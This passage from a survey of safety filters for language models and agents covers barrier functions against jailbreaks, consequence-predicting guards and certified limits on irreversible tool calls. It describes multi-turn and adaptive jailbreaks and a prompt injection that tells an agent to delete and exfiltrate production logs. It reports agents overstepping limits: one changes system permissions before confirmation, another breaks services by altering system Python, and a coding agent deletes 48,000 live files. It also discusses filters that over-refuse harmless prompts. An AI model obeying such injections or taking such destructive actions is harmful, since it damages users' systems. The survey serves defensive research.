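| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The known attacks almost stopped working, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time against Gemma. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Tran and colleagues say the filter also preserves mathematical ability, but Qwen2-1.5B solved only about half as many math problems with the filter as without it. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop in this model, so the barrier function may not be the cause.

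A stronger correction gives more protection but makes the model much less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on the knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.77% of the test prompts without a filter, an average of 4.74% with a single barrier, and 0.86% with all 14 merged. When they replaced the neural networks with linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries, the merged filter left 2.89% harmful. Flat boundaries therefore removed most of the harmful responses, though the neural networks' curved boundaries removed more. With the formula, the filter takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for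 an earlier method that runs an optimisation each time.

### A conversation as the trajectory

Some attacks spread a harmful request over several messages that look innocent one by one. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore treat each turn of a conversation as one step. The user's message u is the action, and a learned state x summarises the conversation so far. One network predicts how x changes after a message. Another predicts how a judge, GPT-4o, would rate the model's reply on a five-point scale of harm. From these predictions they calculate

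s(x, u) = P(harmful rating) − highest probability of any safe rating,

and the filter refuses the message if s(x, u) + η ≥ 0. Unlike a margin function, s is positive on the harmful side.

Hu and colleagues define their barrier function as the highest value of s(x, u) + η over every message a user might plausibly send next. They prove that the conversation stays safe if this maximum is negative at every turn and stays negative after the worst plausible message. The proof assumes that the predicted ratings are correct. Because nobody can list every plausible message, they assume during training that their recorded attacks include the worst ones. At run time, the filter tests only the message the user has sent.

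The filter was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and then used with other models. With η = 0.001, it reduced the success rates of three multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o from 60% to 4%, from 57% to 26%, and from 73% to 33%. A filter trained without two of the attacks still reduced their success rates against Llama 3, from 43% to 18% and from 41% to 15%. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a newer defence for multi-turn conversations, uses this filter as a comparison because it is the closest published method with available code.

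The filter's scores can be very close together. In one recorded conversation, an early question about heist films scored −0.0010, and a later request to plan a heist scored 0.0002. This may explain why a tiny change in η can have a large effect. For Llama 3, raising η from 0 to 0.001 cut one attack's success rate from 12% to 4%, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 47%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower test score to the filter refusing exam questions that come without any surrounding conversation.

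### Why almost any score can become a barrier function

The most general mathematical result comes from *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025), which modifies the language model by adding an artificial token before the prompt. A controller changes that token's internal representation as the text passes through the network. Time here means depth in the network, which the paper treats as continuous, so a "trajectory" runs from the first layer to the last while the model calculates a single new token.

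The barrier function is

h = c − (toxicity score of the last token's representation),

where c is the highest acceptable toxicity. The controller acts on the first token, but h depends on the last one. It can therefore change only how fast h is changing, much as a driver's pedal changes a car's speed and only then its position. Silvestre and colleagues handle this delay with a second function,

h₁ = dh/dt + α(h),

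where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As long as the controller keeps h₁ at zero or above, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), which is the ordinary barrier condition.

The controller can keep the text from turning harmful if two conditions hold near the boundary of the safe region. The toxicity score must change in at least one direction, and the first token must be able to push the last token in every direction. The second condition depends on a determinant calculated from the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how tokens influence one another. The determinant is an analytic function of these weights and is nonzero for some choice of them, so it can be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that a toxicity classifier defines a barrier function for almost every choice of weights.

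"Almost every" applies to each state separately. A simple analogy is the expression w − y, where w is a weight and y a state. For any fixed y, it is non-zero for every w except one, but whatever the value of w, it is zero at the state y = w. A finished model has fixed weights and passes through many states, so Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require checking the actual weights over the whole region in which the filter will operate.

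The theorem also places no limit on how hard the controller may push the first token. A controller with unlimited influence over the last token can keep it out of almost any region, just as a car with unlimited brakes could stop in front of any wall. The result therefore describes the controller's power over the representation and doesn't depend on what the score means. A smooth score for cheerfulness would work just as well. If the sign of the toxicity score were reversed, the controller would keep the text toxic under the same conditions.

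Silvestre and colleagues do not design the controller and report no experiments. Singh and colleagues supply a controller that also keeps a set distance from the boundary, and test it in simulations on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They state that their guarantees are about the mathematical model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The mathematical model leaves out, among other things, separate layers, rounding errors and the random choice of tokens.

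### From a classifier's score to harmless text

Singh and colleagues give a condition under which a guarantee for one score carries over to another. Their method needs a smooth classifier, so it may have to use an approximation of the intended one. If the two scores never differ by more than η, and the filter keeps the approximate margin at ε or more, then

intended margin ≥ ε − η.

The intended classifier therefore labels the text safe whenever ε is larger than η. The same argument would work for human judgement if someone could show that a classifier never differs from it by more than η. But η has to cover every text the model could produce, including those an attacker searches for, and accuracy on a test set is only an average. BarrierSteer, for example, stopped almost every known attack on Gemma but only some of the adaptive ones.

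A classifier can also measure the wrong thing. UltraSafety, one of the prompt sets Karnik and Bansal used, consists of 3,000 harmful instructions. Their classifier rated only 0.4% to 4% of the five models' unfiltered responses as offensive. Some of the remaining responses may have been refusals, but a polite and accurate answer to a dangerous question would also pass a test for offensive language.

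Even a classifier that matched human judgments of every sentence would classify the chatbot's advice to take a bowl as harmless, because the harm in that example depends on what the child does next.

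## Does predicting consequences work better than judging text?

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens after a language model acts, in order to catch delayed harms like the metal bowl in the microwave. Their filter, ReGuard, learns from simulated outcomes such as crashes and overspent budgets. When it rejects an action, it supplies a different one instead of refusing.

### From text to the world

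An *agent* is a language model that acts through software, for example by clicking on a web page. It reads a text description of its surroundings and writes an action, a. Software or a person then carries out the action. The letter "C" might mean a left turn, or the number "1" might mean a click that removes an item from a shopping cart. This changes the world to a new state, s′, and the agent reads a new description.

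The margin function l(s) depends only on the state of the world. In the bank-balance example, a balance of $2,300 and monthly living costs of $2,000 give a margin of $300, no matter how the agent words its next purchase.

The filter can't observe s directly. It uses a latent state that the language model computes from the last H observations o and actions a:

z_t = E(o_{t−H}, …, o_t, a_{t−H}, …, a_{t−1})

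The history can contain facts that the current page doesn't show, such as an order the agent placed earlier.

The safety value function, computed from this latent state, is

V(z) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of l(s_t)

ReGuard applies the usual switching rule to Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a first. It allows action a if Q(z, a) is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q.

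### Training a language model to estimate safety

Pandya and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from 2024. A language model derives each token's probability from a number called a *logit*. They retrained the model so that these numbers became safety values. It tries actions in a simulator, receives the margin after each one, and learns to satisfy

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{ l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

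This is the latent safety filter's discounted equation, rewritten for actions, with γ = 0.99. Each token in a message counts as an action, but the world changes only when the model ends the message. The discount applies only at that point, so a longer message doesn't make a future crash count for less.

A model trained only for safety can start producing gibberish. To prevent this, Pandya and colleagues let it choose only from the original model's most probable tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability. They avoid the usual penalty for departing from the original model because it would change the values, and zero would no longer separate safe from unsafe.

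For longer texts, this restriction wasn't enough. ReGuard then draws each token with a probability proportional to

exp{ (L(z, a) + β Q(z, a)) / T },

where L is the original logit, β is the weight given to safety, and T controls randomness. Suppose two tokens have logits of 24 and 23 and safety values of −0.05 and 0.05. With T = 1, the original model prefers the first token by 2.7 to 1. With β = 38, the totals become 22.1 and 24.9, and the filter prefers the second by about 16 to 1. Pandya and colleagues used this blending only where the filter advises a simulated driver in full sentences. In the driving and shopping tests below, each answer was a single token.

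### Driving from a written description

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. The agent reads distances and angles and steers left, right or straight ahead. The car fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the track. Training also included the goal of reaching the far end, so a positive value means the car can still get there safely.

For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained two policies on judgments of individual actions. One learned from a language model that judged whether each action would keep the car safe. The other learned from a policy that knew the car's exact state and had been trained on long-term outcomes.

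| Policy steering the car | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes, exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard's fallback policy | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step verdicts from the exact-state policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| One-step verdicts from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

One-step training worked even better than ReGuard when the verdicts were correct, but getting correct verdicts required solving the long-term problem first. The language model judge was also asked about the future, but it couldn't predict it well enough. The comparison therefore supports learning from real outcomes more than it supports any particular training method.

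ReGuard's monitor seriously overestimates its fallback policy's ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which that policy failed. Its judgments of whether a situation was still recoverable almost always matched the exact-state policy's (F1 of 0.99), and it refused only 1% of actions after which a good driver could have stayed safe. But the missed failures violate one of the two conditions of Hsu and colleagues' proof, which requires a filter to approve an action only if its fallback policy can keep the system safe afterwards. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

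ReGuard also worked as a filter around three language models of different sizes without being retrained for each, and all three had a higher success rate with it than with the alternatives. One alternative was LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, retrained to detect actions that would cause a crash at the next step. Adding a fallback policy to this classifier hardly helped, even when that policy could drive well by itself, because the classifier flagged crashes too late for the car to turn away.

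### Shopping with a budget of $50

In the shopping test, an agent has at most five chances to remove items from a cart before checkout. The margin is $50 minus the cart's total. Carts can start over budget, so only the final total counts.

A smaller example shows why the order of removals matters. A cart contains headphones for $35, a lamp for $30, a jumper for $25 and a mug for $10. The agent may remove two items.

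| First removal | Total afterwards | Best second removal | Total at checkout | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | $65 | lamp | $35 | 15 |
| Lamp | $70 | headphones | $35 | 15 |
| Jumper | $75 | headphones | $40 | 10 |
| Mug | $90 | headphones | $55 | −5 |

If the agent removes the mug first, it can no longer avoid overspending, because any two of the three remaining items cost at least $55. A check on the current total can't single out this mistake, because removing any one item lowers the total but leaves the cart over budget. The value function rejects only the mug's removal, so the agent can still choose any of the other three items to remove. A user who wants the headphones can still buy them with the mug for $45.

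In Pandya and colleagues' test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training, and the untrained Llama-3.2-1B kept five. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems. If they were a random sample, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate from 47% to almost 100%. The comparison models in the driving and shopping tests date from 2024 and 2025, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The results can't show whether a current model would need such a filter to stay within a budget.

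### When is refusing safe?

In the driving test, the retrained LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. A moving car wouldn't stop just because the model refused to answer. LlamaGuard also didn't help any of the models reach the end of the track more often.

Waiting before a payment usually does no harm, because the money stays in the account and a person can review the cart later. In these cases refusal works as a fallback, since it leaves a state that is safe and stays safe. Exceptions include a bill that falls due and a transfer that is already halfway through. Refusal must also stop the purchase. If checkout follows automatically after five steps, the agent has to cancel the order to avoid overspending, because doing nothing lets the checkout go ahead.

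An agent that refuses safely is still less useful if it abandons the whole task. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of usefulness with a guard that judges one step at a time.

### Judging one tool call at a time

Mou and colleagues' TS-Guard reads the user's request, the interaction history and the proposed *tool call*, such as a command to send an email. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. It was trained on labelled examples to make these judgments and doesn't simulate what the call would do.

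Many of the attacks were *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. TS-Guard was right on 92% of recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but was right on only 56% of calls overall because it flagged so many safe ones.

The same guard can either end the task when it finds an unsafe call or explain the problem and let the agent try again. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, the two responses gave similar protection but very different task completion:

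| Response to an unsafe call | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and let the agent retry | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The explanation itself contributed to this. On another benchmark, with a different agent, attacks succeeded in 26% of cases when the agent received only a safety rating, and in 7% when it received the full analysis. Mou and colleagues report that harmful tool calls fell by an average of 65% across their tests. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that operate a computer, in which the agent proposes another action from the same screen when the guard blocks one.

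Feedback is a weaker fallback than the one in a classical safety filter, because nothing ensures that the agent's next proposal will be better. It works as long as the situation doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is usually the case when the agent is managing email but not when it is driving a car.

### Predicting effects without a simulator

ReGuard needs a simulator that can detect when real harm has occurred. A copy of a shopping site can calculate a cart's total exactly, but it is much harder to simulate whether a leaked file hurt someone or whether deleted logs mattered in an audit months later. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators don't exist for many of the things agents do. Several newer guards use a learned world model instead.

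In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to describe an action's immediate and long-term effects and compare them with a list of safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. In one case they observed, an agent changed a computer's system-wide version of Python to make a project run. This worked, but it broke other services that depended on the old version.

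On 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, SafePred raised the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule from 22% to 34%, and compliance with the rules from 87% to 99%. The evidence is weaker for long-term risks. On 44 tasks that test these risks, the agent complied with the rules 100% of the time with SafePred and 93.2% with a guard that judges only the current step, which implies a difference of only three tasks. With a general safety instruction, the agent also complied in every task but completed only one. A language model judged compliance in all these tests.

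*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles the latent safety filter. Its world model summarises the run so far in a latent state of fixed size and predicts how the next action will change that state. From this prediction, one network estimates whether the action is itself hazardous, and another estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard. The second network's training target is 1 at the hazard and just before it, and falls towards zero for earlier steps.

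On a benchmark where risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues had trained and calibrated it on other runs from that benchmark. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs. Each DreamGuard check took about 25 milliseconds on average across the benchmarks, whereas SafePred needed more than seven seconds.

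DreamGuard can pause or block an action but can't provide a safe replacement. Like Karnik and Bansal's value function, its risk score includes no maximum over actions, so a high score means harm is likely but may still be avoidable.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao et al., 2026) directly compares a guard that predicts consequences, Vanguard, with TS-Guard. Vanguard first writes a short summary of what is likely to happen, then judges whether the run is safe. It learned from about 75,000 examples in which language models played both the agent and its tools, with labels from GPT-5.5. The table shows how often runs ended unsafely on a benchmark that requires long-term planning on a computer.

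| Guard | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| TS-Guard | 33.2% |
| Vanguard, trained without prediction | 21.1% |
| Vanguard, trained to predict but not predicting at run time | 16.3% |
| Vanguard | 7.5% |
| Vanguard, given the true future | 5.3% |

The clearest evidence that predicting consequences helps comes from a comparison of Vanguard with TS-Guard. On AgentDojo, Vanguard allowed fewer attacks than TS-Guard (5.4% against 8.0%) and didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Prediction accounts for roughly half of Vanguard's advantage, since a version trained without it was already better than TS-Guard. TS-Guard also had to end the run when it found a problem, so the comparison leaves out the feedback that had worked well in Mou and colleagues' tests.

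### Does the content of the prediction matter?

A guard that predicts consequences also interrupts the agent and makes it reconsider, which could improve safety even if the predictions were poor. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects. They tested four agents under three conditions: without predictions, with predictions available on request, and with a compulsory check before each eligible action. The first benchmark covered digital office work and was scored from 0 to 100.

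| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: on request | Safety: compulsory | Completion: none | Completion: on request | Completion: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

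Compulsory checks made all four agents safer on these tasks, while optional predictions made two of them slightly less safe. The checks used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent alone. In simulated household tasks, the checks raised Gemini's share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful from 20% to 33%, but lowered that share for the other three agents.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions that Qwen received in the office tasks. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions raised safety to 90.1, the highest score they report for this agent, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score alone can't show that a guard's predictions are good.

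The predictions also became less reliable further ahead. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky steps when predicting beyond the next action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were safe.

In a final variant, the guard ran each proposed action in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment, and reported what happened. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with a language model's predictions. The sandbox gives reliable information about one step, but a later step can still cause harm. In the cart example, a sandbox would correctly show that removing the mug brings the total to $90. The guard would also have to try the second removal to find out that the budget can no longer be met.

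## Can the risk of an irreversible tool call be bounded?

The guards for agents described so far learned to recognise or predict harm, but none came with an upper limit on the harm they would still let through. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) calculates such a limit for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment. The method uses logs of past tool calls and requires no training. The limit applies to any language model behind the filter, so a company can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

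### From a transcript to a few facts

An agent's full state is its transcript, meaning every prompt, tool call and reply so far. Transcripts can grow without limit and rarely repeat, so nobody can count how often a call went wrong in a given state. Baheri and Wei therefore reduce the transcript to a short list of *predicates*, yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses for the application. Their file-system example uses four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. These allow only 16 combinations, however long the transcript gets.

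The actions also form a finite list of call types. A type can include a class of arguments, so "delete in production" and "delete elsewhere" count as different actions. The fallback is an action called *halt*, which ends the run and hands control to a person.

The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Given the predicates and the next call, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to the probabilities of what happens next.
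2. Harm is permanent, so a run that enters the failure set stays there.
3. Until harm has happened, halting is always possible and always safe.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

The engineer must also list every possible outcome of a call, but does not need to give their probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if a possible outcome is missing from the list. Including impossible outcomes only makes the result more cautious.

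Under the third assumption, an agent that has done no harm can always avoid doing any, unlike a car that is going too fast to stop. The unsafe set is therefore no larger than the failure set. The remaining danger is that a permitted call does harm or enables another permitted call that does. The assumption fails for a half-finished bank transfer.

### What 1,000 harmless calls can show

For each combination of state and call, the logs show how often each outcome followed. Baheri and Wei surround these frequencies with a *confidence set*, which contains all the probability distributions within a certain distance of them. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the radius of the set is

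β = √[ (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) R / δ ) ].

Here n is the number of logged calls, k is the number of possible outcomes, and R is the number of state-action pairs whose outcome is uncertain. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities.

Suppose there are 50 state-action pairs, each with two possible outcomes, harm and no harm, and the engineer wants 95% confidence. The logarithm is then ln(2 × 50 / 0.05) = ln(2,000), or about 7.6. After 1,000 calls without harm, β is √(2 × 7.6 / 1,000), or about 0.123. Any increase in the probability of harm lowers the probability of no harm equally, so the distance counts every change twice. The highest probability of harm in the set is therefore β/2, or about 6%. Over ten such calls, the certified risk is 1 − (1 − 0.062)¹⁰, or about 47%.

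| Logged calls, all harmless | β | Certified risk of one call | Certified risk of ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.123 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 1.9% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.2% | 2% |

Because the certified risk of one call falls with the square root of the number of logs, a hundred times as many logs reduce it only tenfold. To certify a risk of at most 5% over ten calls, an engineer would need about 145,000 logged calls of that type, all of them harmless.

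This is partly due to the formula, which gives the same radius whether harm never occurred or occurred in half of the calls. When each call has only two possible outcomes, an exact binomial bound at the same confidence level limits the risk to about 0.7% per call after 1,000 harmless calls, or about 7% over ten calls. According to Baheri and Wei, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact bound of this kind, though with samples from a simulator.

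Working agents may avoid a tool after it fails, so the number of times a call appears in their logs can depend on how earlier calls turned out. Formulas for a sample of fixed size don't account for this. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a sample size n for each pair before looking at the logs, then use the first n outcomes and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n outcomes, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, so a call with harm on its list has a certified risk of 100%.

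### Why the bound holds for any model

The next step is to calculate the risk of a whole run. Let r_k(s) be the certified risk of harm within the next k calls from state s. It is 1 in the failure set and 0 after a halt. With no calls left, it is also 0 in every other state. For more calls, the program computes

r_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) r_{k−1}(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set for call a in state s, q is a distribution in that set, and the sum runs over the possible next states. In the example of 1,000 harmless calls, this gives 6% for one call, 12% for two and 47% for ten.

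The first maximum selects the most dangerous call that the filter permits, because the base policy might make that call. This differs from the safety Bellman equation, where the maximum over actions selects the safest action. The second maximum selects the most dangerous probabilities that are consistent with the logs.

Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, the true risk within T calls is at most r_T(s₀) for every base policy that makes only permitted calls. This includes a policy that chooses calls to cause harm. They prove the bound one call at a time. A model's choice of call may depend on the whole transcript, but by the first assumption, the probabilities of what follows a given call are the same for any model. No choice can be riskier than the worst permitted call, and if the model chooses at random, its risk is an average over permitted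 calls, which can't exceed the maximum either.

The guarantee contains two probabilities. With δ = 0.05 and a limit of 10% on the risk, up to one set of logs in twenty could produce a certificate that is too low, and an engineer with only one set can't tell whether it is one of these. Even if the certificate is valid, up to one run in ten may end in harm.

Baheri and Wei's contribution is to obtain a guarantee from ordinary logs, in which nobody controlled how often each call occurred. They don't present independence from the base policy as new, since earlier filters of this type have it too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove the stronger result that their filter admits every safe policy and excludes the unsafe ones. It does this by tracking how much of the permitted risk remains during a run.

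### Forbidding as little as possible

A filter that permits only halting satisfies any limit on risk, but the agent can't do anything. Baheri and Wei look for a filter that keeps the certified risk within a chosen budget ε while leaving the agent as much freedom as possible. There are too many possible filters to try them all, so their program uses a *greedy search*, which takes the best single step each time. It starts by permitting everything, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the budget.

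The search weights each call by how often a competent agent would use it in that state, then forbids the calls that most reduce risk for the least lost usefulness, so it first forbids calls that the task never needs. Minimising only the number of forbidden calls would often trap the agent at its starting point, because that can prevent harm with the fewest prohibitions. The search also gives priority to steps that leave the goal within reach. It always ends with a certified filter, though not necessarily the least restrictive one.

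A filter's score is usually misleading if the same data was used to choose the filter. Baheri and Wei can still use the same logs to choose and certify a filter, because their confidence sets describe the environment and are valid for all possible filters at once.

They first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid, where they could calculate the true risk. The agent had to travel between opposite corners in 16 moves without entering the nine cells in the middle, and its moves slipped with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst possible controller was almost certain to enter the forbidden cells. With a filter built from 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10%, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed within both the certified risk and the budget every time.

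The filter was more cautious than necessary. It forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if Baheri and Wei could have used the outcomes they discarded.

### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The second test used a simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorised change in production after obtaining confirmation. The agent could cause harm either by changing its permissions in production before it had confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that did neither.

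Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each with a competent agent and a hostile one. The competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs with every filter.

| Filter | Certified risk | Harm with a hostile agent | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
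| Forbids whatever occurred fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first filter treats events that never occurred as impossible, so it certifies a dangerous system as perfectly safe. If a call has never occurred in some state, Baheri and Wei's filter considers every outcome on its list possible and blocks the call if any of them could lead to harm.

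The logs therefore don't have to contain failures, but somebody has to know which failures are possible. With 4,000 logged outcomes per pair, the formula for β would leave a risk of about 3% for any permitted call whose list of possible outcomes includes harm, so a certificate of zero risk must depend mainly on the engineer's lists.

Baheri and Wei then used the same filter on language models, without rebuilding it. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, each at two levels of randomness. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, with 150 runs each. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection with instructions to delete the production logs and send them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could propose another, but a fourth block in a row ended the run.

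| Controller | Unsafe runs, no filter | Unsafe runs, filter | Successful runs, no filter | Successful runs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The models in the table ran at the lower level of randomness. None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 filtered runs, so each controller's rate of harm is at most 2% and the average rate is at most 0.29%, at 95% confidence. The injection succeeded against the 7B model in 31 of 39 attempts without the filter. The filter stopped it by blocking 39 deletions, without impairing the model's normal work.

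The 3B model became more successful with the filter. It tended to change its permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call, it went back and asked. Retrying may help less in richer environments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

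The file system was also an easy case for the predicates. Baheri and Wei designed both the environment and the predicates, and the models could reply only by naming one of six tools. An agent with access to a command line can write any command, and somebody has to sort those commands into types.

### An alarm instead of a bound

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also reduces an agent's situation to predicates and learns from recorded runs. Its monitor counts how often one combination of predicates follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

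In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot plans to leave, ProbGuard estimates the probability of staying safe at 86%. Because this is below θ = 0.9, ProbGuard warns the robot, which can turn off the stove before leaving.

The Markov chain does not represent the agent's action separately, so its probabilities depend on both the agent's choices and the environment's behaviour. A new model that chooses differently would need a new chain. Baheri and Wei avoid this by recording what follows each call and assuming the agent makes the worst possible call.

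Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. ProbGuard warned before every violation. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and the shortest was useless because one check takes about 0.1 seconds. At θ = 0.5 the false alarm rate was 75%. At θ = 0.7 the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

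In simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a warning worked better than stopping the run:

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5.

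ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee too. With enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. That requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios, and a stronger version of the guarantee requires 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. They also note that it covers only errors in the estimated probabilities, not badly chosen predicates.

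### The price of a missing predicate

Baheri and Wei can put a price on predicates that are slightly wrong. Suppose two transcripts with the same predicates can lead to different outcome probabilities, but the distance between these is never more than η. The certified risk then rises by at most

T η / 2

over T calls, as long as the lists of outcomes are still complete. With ten calls and η = 0.01, this adds five percentage points, which would use up the entire 5% budget of the file-system test.

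An engineer can partly check the predicates against the logs. If the predicates are sufficient, the next state should not depend on the previous one, given the current state and the call. Baheri and Wei found no sign of such dependence in the file system when they used all four predicates. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, they detected dependence in four of the seven state-action pairs that had enough data.

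The test covers only situations that occur in the logs and looks back only one step, so it can never prove that a set of predicates is adequate, only that it is inadequate. *Certified* therefore means safe relative to the chosen predicates. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of which rules a filter can enforce, makes the same qualification.

An agent that is missing one fact can do irreversible damage. In a September 2026 case reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, an agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained *junctions*, links that look like folders but point to another location. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

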